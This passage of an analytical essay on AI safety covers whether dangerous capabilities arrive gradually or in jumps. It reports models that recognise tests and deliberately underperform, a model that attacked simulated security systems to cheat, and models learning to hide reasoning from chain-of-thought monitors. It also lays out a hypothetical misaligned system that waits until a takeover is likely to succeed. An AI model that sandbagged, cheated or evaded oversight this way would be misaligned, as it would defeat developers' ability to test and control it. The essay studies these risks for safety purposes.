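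Other developers acknowledge the problem. Anthropic says it can't guarantee meeting its standards for misaligned systems, because AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing." Google's framework includes a capability level for stealth and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and that assessment includes a section on test awareness and deliberate underperformance.

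Test awareness also makes good behavior harder to interpret. OpenAI gave models very hard tasks in a simulated environment where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI attributes Astra's behavior to better alignment, which may be right, but a model that recognized that it was being tested could have behaved the same way.

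OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a gradual path toward losing control of a model. At the lowest of three tiers, a model can tell that it is being tested if prompted to consider this, and may do slightly worse on purpose when instructed to. At the middle tier, it can reliably evade detection across various evaluation methods. At the highest, monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that the model is evading human control, so monitoring alone can't establish that a model is below this tier. The developer has to notice the danger earlier, which requires models to pass through the lower tiers slowly enough for someone to respond. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, and they describe what might happen without measuring how quickly test awareness has grown.

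### Reasoning without a written trace

Developers can partly make up for unreliable tests by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts or answers. This can reveal, for example, that a model thinks it is probably in a test. Since August 2026, OpenAI has monitored all of Astra's internal work with tools in this way. Automated systems examine its actions and whatever reasoning is available, and alert staff if they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

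Chain-of-thought monitoring depends on models writing down the reasoning that matters. If a model could solve hard problems without visible reasoning, the monitor could examine only the model's actions. A model might also learn to control what it writes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that using a monitor's verdicts as a training signal could lead a system to hide bad behavior rather than give it up. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* places the ability to evade chain-of-thought monitoring in its middle tier, so a model could have that ability before reaching the most dangerous tier.

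Monitoring a model's written reasoning could fail suddenly even if the ability to reason silently grew gradually. Suppose every dangerous task a developer worries about takes ten to twelve steps of reasoning, and a model can do five steps without writing them down. If each new version can do one more, the next four versions still have to write down some of their reasoning on every task. The fifth can do the ten-step tasks silently, and the seventh can do all of them silently, so the monitor goes from covering every task to covering none within three versions.

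A developer could apply a safety margin here too by measuring how many steps a model can complete when told to answer immediately and setting a warning threshold at seven steps. This would work only if the model performed as well as it could on the test. OpenAI also uses detectors that read a model's internal activity and don't depend on written reasoning. But in its monitoring system, these detectors only flag possible problems, and the automated systems that investigate those problems still rely partly on whatever reasoning is available.

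## Emergent abilities and how they are measured

A safety margin protects a developer only if a model's skill at a dangerous task doesn't leap from one test to the next. The best-known evidence that it might leap comes from research on emergent abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a graph of performance against scale, the line stays near random guessing up to some model size and then climbs well above it.

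One reported case is arithmetic with two- or three-digit numbers. Small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a common measure of its size). Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, with the rise at 68 billion. Another case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat guessing at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they had proposed, so they had underestimated what more scale could do.

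### The effect of the metric

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that most of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

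| Accuracy per token | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Accuracy per token rises by 19 points from the top row to the bottom, while accuracy on whole answers rises by 79 points. A model that gets half of its tokens right would get a whole answer right about once in a thousand attempts. It would probably score zero on a 100-question test, the same as a model with no ability.

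Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to the smooth trends that researchers find in a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Suppose the loss per token falls with the number of parameters N as (c/N)ᵃ, where c and a are positive constants. The chance of getting one token right is then e^(−(c/N)ᵃ), and the chance of getting L tokens right is

e^(−L(c/N)ᵃ).

This formula is smooth, but to get an L-token answer right as often as a smaller model gets a single token right, a model needs L^(1/a) times as many parameters. If a is 0.5, a ten-token answer requires 100 times as many parameters. Longer answers therefore put more of the small models on the flat part of the curve, where their scores look like zero.

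Multiple-choice tests create jumps in another way, because a model earns credit only if it gives the right option the highest probability. Suppose successive models give the right option on a two-option question probabilities of 0.40, 0.47, 0.53 and 0.60. Their grades are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared distance between that probability and 1, falls steadily from 0.36 to 0.28, 0.22 and 0.16.

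To test the explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues gave four sizes of GPT-3 multiplication and addition problems. On longer answers, accuracy jumped as the models got larger, but performance improved smoothly when the same answers were scored by how many tokens needed changing to correct them. When the researchers added more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance under the original all-or-nothing scoring. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities that others had identified appeared under two metrics, multiple-choice grading and exact match with the right answer. That share could be high because many tests use those metrics, so the rescored GPT-3 answers are better evidence. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tests also disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score.

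Wei and colleagues had already noticed part of this on six BIG-Bench tasks, where small models that scored near zero were still getting better at predicting the right answer. But the researchers couldn't tell from this improvement at what size the scores would start to rise.

### When only the whole answer counts

A bank transfer with nine of the ten digits in the account number right still goes to the wrong account. For many uses of AI, including harmful ones, only complete success counts, so a metric that gives partial credit doesn't measure what matters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges this, even though the plan it sets out for Google DeepMind relies on continuity and the opposite conclusion would support it. The paper says that people often ultimately care about the all-or-nothing metric, and that nobody has shown how to predict it from the partial-credit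 metric, which improves smoothly. It also warns of hindsight bias, since researchers may find the smooth metric only after they have seen a jump in the all-or-nothing one.

Even a model's probability for the right option may not be enough to predict whether it answers a multiple-choice question correctly. A model that gives the right option a probability of 40 percent is marked correct if the other three options get 20 percent each, but incorrect if one of them gets 50 percent.

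*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, defines emergence in terms of a sequence of models and a particular measure. Under that definition, the same models can show a jump on one measure and none on another, and both results can be correct. A developer therefore has to determine which measure tracks the harm.

Google DeepMind's researchers still think the evidence favors continuity. They searched the literature and found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90 percent in one step. Most reported jumps were smaller than 50 points. Their two examples of very large jumps were GPT-3 on a set of math word problems and GPT-4 on a test called Hindsight Neglect. Both came with a roughly tenfold increase in training computation, so intermediate models might have shown gradual improvement. They add that the harms they worry about most require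 a model to carry out complex plans reliably.

The need for reliability delays the danger but makes it arrive faster once models are close to reliable enough. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time completes the plan 12 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step it completes the plan 36 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 82 percent of the time.

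### How an overseer can fail suddenly

The same arithmetic applies to the overseer. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, and its flaw is that the last step contradicts an assumption made in the first. The overseer will notice only if she follows every step in between. If she follows each one with probability 0.999, she catches the flaw 90 percent of the time. At 0.99 she catches it 37 percent of the time, and at 0.97 only 5 percent. A system whose steps are slightly harder to follow could therefore cause an overseer who catches most flaws of this kind to miss nearly all of them.

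Decomposition helps her when the flaw lies within a single step, because she then has to understand only that step and would catch the flaw 97 percent of the time. She is most likely to miss flaws that depend on the argument as a whole.

Her judgment can also fail suddenly if she notices only flaws that stand out by a certain amount. Suppose each flaw has a visibility score, and she notices those that score above 50. The scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, and each generation of systems lowers the average by 5 points.

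| Generation | Average visibility of flaws | Share she catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 60 | 98% |
| 3 | 55 | 84% |
| 4 | 50 | 50% |
| 5 | 45 | 16% |
| 6 | 40 | 2% |

The systems change by the same amount each generation. After two generations, a developer who tracks only her success rate has seen it fall by two points and might expect it to be 96 percent next. Four generations later, she catches almost nothing. Tracking average visibility would have revealed the problem earlier, but she would have had to think of measuring it beforehand. A practical substitute might be to plant flaws of varying subtlety in the systems' work and record how long she takes to find each one. If she still finds them all but takes twice as long as before, her success rate may soon fall sharply.

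### Different outcomes from the same training

Several recent experiments found abrupt differences that remain under smooth metrics, which suggests that scoring does not explain every jump.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models many times, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as a model's starting parameters. In one experiment, they used 200 seeds for each model size, training the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then testing them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups, with some models mostly succeeding and others failing. As model size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure of error.

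Developers rarely see this pattern, because they usually train one large model of each size. Suppose 30 percent of runs would succeed at one size and 60 percent at the next. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 42 percent chance of seeing the ability appear between them (0.7 × 0.6) and a 12 percent chance of seeing it disappear (0.3 × 0.4). So continuity in inputs can hold for the odds of success but fail for the particular models she trains.

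Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its final layers 80 times and retrained it on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions from a test called MMLU. When MMLU questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most runs scored near zero. At 10 percent, some runs still scored near zero while others reached at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing among four options. Above 20 percent, every run scored around 25 percent or higher. Many of the successful runs had learned little more than to answer in the right format. But the split did not appear in the models' ordinary training loss, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed it.

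### Circuits that form abruptly

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for what changes inside a model when an ability appears. They studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. One task was to continue a sequence that had started to repeat. All the models of the two largest sizes learned it, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied between seeds.

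Within a single run, the probability the model gave the right token stayed very low, then rose sharply between two consecutive saved checkpoints. Probability is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump. The checkpoints were mostly 1,000 training steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the change took less than 1 percent of training, though it may have been smooth within that interval.

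The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. To test whether the heads caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint just after it into the checkpoint just before it. The earlier model could then do the task. It already had everything else it needed, but this could not be seen from its score of nearly zero.

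The best-known example of such a circuit is the induction head. If "Ramanujan" followed "Srinivasa" earlier in a text, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Ramanujan" after the next "Srinivasa". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that these heads form during a short window of training, when models also get better at using earlier parts of a text. The window didn't coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings, and it also appeared when the researchers trained small models on different data. In a later experiment with a small model, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the model first learned to pick at random between the two labels in its input. Its accuracy then rose suddenly to 99.99 percent as the induction circuit formed.

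Watching for such circuits may not give a developer any warning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, states that changes in behavior and internal changes need not happen at the same time or be equally abrupt.

### Thresholds in pretraining loss

Some abilities appear at about the same pretraining loss, whatever the size of the model. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found this for two abilities involved in recalling a sequence from earlier in the input, although larger models acquired each ability after fewer training examples.

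Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested the idea on a larger scale. They trained more than 30 models, of 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them twelve tests. On eight tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, exam questions and math word problems in the two languages, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the exams, the researchers also used two continuous metrics and again saw performance rise sharply below a loss threshold. One of these metrics, the Brier score, began improving earlier, but they argue that a better Brier score doesn't always mean better performance.

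Past the threshold, scores climbed gradually instead of jumping, as with the pretraining threshold in weak-to-strong generalization. A gradual climb is less dangerous than a jump, because a developer who tests often enough will see low scores before high ones. Pretraining loss is also fairly predictable, so a developer who knows the threshold for an ability can estimate when a future model will reach it. But the developer can find the threshold only by studying a model that has already crossed it.

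### Grokking

Sometimes a model generalizes long after it appears to have stopped learning, which researchers call grokking. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes how Power and colleagues discovered it. Their models first memorized the training examples almost perfectly while doing no better than chance on new ones. Much later, accuracy on the new examples suddenly became perfect. The training loss showed no sign of this change beforehand, since it had long been close to zero.

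Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, found a similar delay in reinforcement learning, where developers reward a model for solving problems. They used puzzles in the style of Manufactoria, a 2010 game about building factories that sort robots, and invented a programming language for the solutions so that the model couldn't have seen any before. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the test puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each.

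Rewarding only complete solutions taught the model nothing, because it never produced one. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. This helped at first, but progress stalled after about 100 training steps, with fewer than one attempt in 10,000 fully correct. Finally, they started with partial credit and then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps the success rate stayed below 1 percent. Then it rose abruptly, and the model ended up solving nearly all the puzzles in the family.

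This is a serious problem for inability safety cases, which argue that a model is safe because it fails dangerous tasks. A developer who had tested the original model 128 times on each puzzle would have concluded that it lacked the ability, and would have been proved wrong after a few hundred more training steps. Partial credit, a smooth metric that is supposed to reveal hidden progress, had leveled off well before the jump.

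A long plateau doesn't mean that a jump is coming, however. *Too Big to Think* (2025) reports that a model that had memorized arithmetic problems still scored 0 percent on held-out problems after further training. During a plateau, a developer can't tell from test scores alone whether a jump will follow.

### Forecasting performance on a task

Abrupt changes would matter less if developers could forecast them. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) gave an early reason to think they might. The study used results from about 100 public models instead of training new ones. A few underlying capabilities explained the models' performance on many tests, and several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves that could be predicted from smaller models' results. Some earlier graphs had covered a huge range of scales with only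 about five models, which can make a smooth curve look like a jump.

A year later, in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the rest, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped, or followed no clear trend. Small changes in the experiment could also change the trend. On a test of common sense, performance rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, although the two studies used some of the same training data. They differed in the number of answer choices, among other things.

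Forecasting methods have improved since then. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) shows that accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a simple formula if developers keep the ratio of training text to model size fixed. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts how a model's accuracy will change. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for standard S-shaped curves. For safety, though, a low average can hide a large error on a dangerous task. If 65 forecasts were off by one point and the last by 60, the average error would still be below two points.

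Part of the unpredictability comes from careless experiments. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. They couldn't find a reliable trend in the loss when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, but the trend was accurate with 256. However, they conclude from earlier research that better metrics reduce irregular results on tasks without eliminating them.

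*Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026) addresses the problem of flat curves most directly. The researchers gave models part of a worked solution to each problem so that even small models could sometimes succeed. In a series of models called Delphi, accuracy on school math problems stayed near zero until training used about 10²² computing operations. When shown half the words of each solution, models trained with about a thousandth of that computation scored above 7 percent.

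Accuracy rose smoothly with the size of the hint. In its simplest form, their formula is

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))),

where C is the logarithm of the computing power, H is the size of the hint, and the β values are constants that the researchers fit to the data. A hint therefore has the same effect as a certain amount of extra computing power. If β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 6, for example, showing half the solution (H = 0.5) helps as much as raising C by 1.5, which means about 32 times as much computing power. To forecast how a large model will do without help, the researchers fit the formula to small models with hints and then set H to zero.

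A version in which a stronger model supplied the hints predicted the score of the largest Delphi model, 25.9 percent, to within 3 points, although the formula was fitted only to models with at most a thousandth of that model's computing power. An ordinary forecast from the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three sets of problems, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

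Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that such forecasts could help safety teams anticipate dangerous capabilities. The forecasts rely on hints taken from a worked solution. Someone can write that solution for dangers that experts already understand, such as an attack on a software flaw that has since been fixed, but not for a task that no person or AI system can do yet. The developer also has to know which ability to look for.

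### Emergence and differences in kind

People already have nearly all the abilities in these studies, such as adding numbers, understanding words in context, answering exam questions and noticing that a sequence repeats. When GPT-3 became able to add three-digit numbers, people could still check its sums by hand. On this task, GPT-3 differed from its overseers in degree both before and after the jump, so the jump affected only how much warning they had.

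The closest thing to a difference in kind in this research is between models with different numbers of layers, the stages through which a model processes its input. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers. In the addition experiment by Zhao and colleagues, single-layer models failed on longer numbers however wide the layer was.

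But the right help may overcome even a limit like this. A model that writes down intermediate results can use them in later steps, so it may manage a calculation that it couldn't do all at once. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment in which this technique helped models with at least 40 million parameters add eight-digit numbers. For those models, the gap was one of degree. The technique didn't help smaller models, although some other form of help might have.

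Researchers could use hints to test overseers by asking a weak model to judge a stronger model's arguments and giving it more and more of a trusted explanation. If its accuracy rose with the size of the hint, the gap between the models would be one of degree. If it was still guessing after reading the full explanation, that would be evidence of a difference in kind. The experiments by van Adrichem and colleagues don't answer this question, because their models had to finish correct solutions. An overseer has to recognize when a solution is wrong, and a model that can complete a sound argument may still accept an unsound one.

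## Whether overall capability moves in jumps

Google DeepMind's plan can tolerate a sudden gain in one skill, but a sudden gain in general capability would reduce every safety margin at once. Jumps on single tasks are weak evidence that general capability will jump. If a system acquires 100 abilities, each overnight but on a different day, its average score across them rises by at most one percentage point a day. The average jumps only if the system gains many abilities at once, perhaps because they all depend on something it has just learned, such as how to reason about unfamiliar problems.

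### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts, a research group that uses the history of technology to forecast AI progress, looked for jumps in dozens of trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), the group measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Ten events clearly produced jumps of a century or more, including the first transatlantic telegraph, the first nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile. About a third of the trends contained such an event, and on average a trend had one per thousand years. The group had chosen many of the trends because they seemed likely to contain a jump, so the true rate is probably lower.

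These figures measure continuity over time, in calendar years. The George Washington Bridge, which opened in 1931, is on the list because its span of 1,067 meters was nearly twice the previous record. It was a suspension bridge like its predecessors, and much of the jump came from a decision to pay for a far bigger one. A survey that measured progress against money and effort would probably find fewer jumps.

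Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) gives a reason why jumps in capability are rare. When many capable people are trying to improve something, each new version usually follows one that was only slightly worse. The exceptions tend to come from new paradigms, where the earlier effort went into a different principle. Chemical explosives improved slowly for decades, and then the first nuclear weapons released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram. The record temperature for a superconductor stood at 23 kelvin from 1973 until 1986, when researchers found a new class of materials that worked at about 35. That intermediate step gave very little warning, because a material of the same class reached 93 kelvin within about a year.

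Many people already work on AI, so this argument predicts smooth progress as long as developers keep refining the same approach. The best recent candidate for a new approach is the reasoning model, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024.

### Capability indices and task lengths

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether reasoning models broke the trend. The researchers fitted eight curves to early data on four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later models' results. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date.

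Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, best fit the results on three of the measures. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no break in the trend. The other three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can reward correct ones automatically. Progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

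One of the three is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by 6 points a year among models without reasoning, and has risen linearly by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived.

The jump was 6.6 points, from 130 for the best model before September 2024 to 136.6 for OpenAI's o1-mini. That equals about 13 months of progress at the old rate. The full o1 model added another 6 points in December. Between then and June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5, no new record beat the last by more than 3.2 points, which is less than three months of progress at the new rate.

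These jumps are tiny by AI Impacts' standard, but that standard is too lenient for a field that moves this fast. A jump equal to only five years of progress at the current rate would be 70 points, more than the roughly 50 points between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Fable 5. Jumps equal to a century of progress seem to have been rare historically, but a jump of even two or three years' progress could be disastrous for AI safety.

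METR measures AI progress by the 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year. For more recent models, *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months, or roughly ten times a year. At that rate, the horizon grows by about 80 percent between tests three months apart.

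Both trends show a break when plotted against time. It is harder to tell whether they would show one when plotted against inputs, because the inputs changed too. Epoch AI notes that within the same few months, developers started using much more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer. If those count as inputs, capability may have risen smoothly with total inputs.

Small gains on an index can still feel like a jump to users. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that two models from late 2025, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were only incrementally better than earlier ones. But he felt they had crossed a threshold and could now solve many much harder coding problems.

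### The 2026 fall in pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should track progress by pretraining loss, and published figures for his company's models. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explained the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate." Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to each correct token, averaged over a text. A probability of 50 percent gives a loss of 0.69, and 25 percent gives 1.39.

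*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 base models that OpenAI tested on code from its own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the right token grew by about 2 percent a year before the change and 17 percent a year after it.

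Steady growth in computing power would not produce this pattern. Researchers usually find that loss falls with computing power C as

L = L₀ + kC^(−b),

where L₀ is a floor that no model can get below, and k and b are positive constants. If b is 0.1 and computing power grows tenfold every year, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by about 21 percent a year. Each year's drop is then smaller than the last. For loss to fall faster, either the inputs must have grown faster or developers must have found better ways to use them.

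gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes that both happened, after a delay. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI also had spare computing power to apply to the improved method. On this account, the inputs built up for two years and took effect within a few months, so continuity in time failed while continuity in inputs held. gw does not claim to know that this is right, but considers it the explanation to beat.

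The published figures fit this account fairly well. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scored about the same as GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025. So part of the later fall in loss only brought OpenAI's main line of models to a level that OpenAI had already reached with a larger model.

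Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training computation, which would be a better test. If the points lay on a smooth curve, computing power would explain the break. Otherwise, the remaining explanation would be research, which is much harder to measure.

Some of the break may also come from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a small amount of text. The figures also may not correct for a change in how OpenAI divided text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden earlier progress and made the later fall look steeper by comparison.

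The fall happened over several models. OpenAI released seven numbered versions after GPT-5.2, from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2, in about eleven months, although some may share a base model. A developer who tested each one would have seen intermediate systems, but would have had only weeks to study some of them.

Loss is also an incomplete guide to what a model can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. At 6 points a year, that 22-point gain would have taken more than three and a half years. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates that among reasoning models with public weights, capability at a fixed loss rises about half as fast as it does at the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing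 the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published his company's falling loss curve and likewise stressed that loss leaves out reinforcement learning.

Even if loss falls smoothly, the curve doesn't show the order in which abilities will arrive. Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's graph by saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. This is consistent with the thresholds Du and colleagues found, because the researchers located each one only after models had crossed it.

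Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits for pretraining loss and not go past them until they can understand and monitor AI behavior better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but warn that developers would keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using. If someone then lifted or broke the limit, capability could catch up very quickly, so a measure meant to slow progress could cause a sudden jump.

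### AI labor as an input

AI systems do a growing share of AI research, so research labor can grow much faster than companies can hire. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the effect at one company. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's estimate that capability has been rising about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

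Doubling overall progress takes far more than twice the labor. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic. Capability depends on both training compute and the efficiency of the software that uses it. If each normally contributes half of progress and only software speeds up, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Software research in turn needs both labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model in which the two matter equally, progress in software is proportional to

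√(labor × experiment compute),

so tripling it with the same computing power takes nine times the labor. Cotra puts the range at four to nine times, and then raises her estimate to about ten because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelve times.

If AI labor counts as an input, Anthropic's progress may be quite continuous relative to its inputs, and even show diminishing returns, since ten times the labor produced only twice the speed. But better models supply more labor, which produces better models sooner. Cotra calculates that if this compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Overseers would then have very little time, even if progress were continuous relative to inputs.

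The evidence for this is weaker than the headline suggests. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Lorica reports that the estimated speed-up falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's series of notes begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024 and Anthropic's about twofold in late 2025. The industry as a whole did not speed up twice. Anthropic's speed-up could therefore have come from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did.

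Part of it may also be a jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the data fit a sudden gain with Anthropic's Mythos model followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep. Anthropic's fit put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above an earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead of that trend, just within a safety margin of half a year's progress.

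### Eight months on ARC-AGI-3

The steepest recent rise on a test of general reasoning came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then reach the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that people could solve all the games, while frontier models scored under 1 percent in March. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup in November, and his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports 79 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

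This happened quickly, but four numbered versions came between the two results. GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's newest model in March, and GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 followed before GPT-6.2 (Astra). At its usual rate, the Epoch index rises about nine points in eight months. A rise from near zero to more than 70 percent within nine points is steep, but the two results don't show whether any one version made most of the gain.

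The scoring makes the slope steeper because it squares the ratio of a person's number of actions to the player's. A model that needs 12 times as many actions as a person to finish a level gets 0.7 percent. If each new version halved the number of actions, the next three would get 3, 11 and 44 percent. Astra also scored 100 percent when it used software adapted to OpenAI's models, so the surrounding software added about 30 points. Developers could have improved that software at any time, even without a better model.

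### The sharp left turn

Some researchers expect general reasoning to be a threshold past which the methods that kept weaker systems aligned stop working. Soares named this the "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He starts from the observation that skills in different fields share a common core. Evolution never selected people for rocket engineering, but the abilities it did select for were enough to reach the moon. An AI system that acquired such a core could become good at many things nobody trained it to do.

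Soares doesn't expect a system's aims to carry over in the same way. Failures expose false beliefs, as when a bridge built on bad physics falls down, but nothing comparable corrects a wrong goal, because a system can pursue it without being mistaken about any fact. He illustrates this with human evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants, yet people invented contraception once they were intelligent enough.

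Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), the list of lethal problems that Kulveit discussed, adds that rapid gains may simultaneously break many of the conditions that alignment depends on. It also argues that some problems will first appear in systems that are already dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares's book presents this as a gap between "before," when an AI system cannot overpower people, and "after," when it can. Developers will have to rely on methods in the "after" period that they could test only in the "before" period.

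A system's behavior can change suddenly at that point even if its capability rises smoothly. Suppose a misaligned system values cooperating with people at 60, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. It cooperates as long as a takeover's chance of success is below 60 percent. If that chance grows by one point a month, the system behaves perfectly at 59 percent and attempts a takeover at 61, and its developers could not have learned anything about its aims from the previous five years of good behavior.

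Comparing humans with chimpanzees supports the claim that a modest difference in brains can cross a threshold in capability. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same overall structure. Yet only humans build rockets, and chimpanzees' survival now depends on human decisions.

### Replies and the order of danger and usefulness

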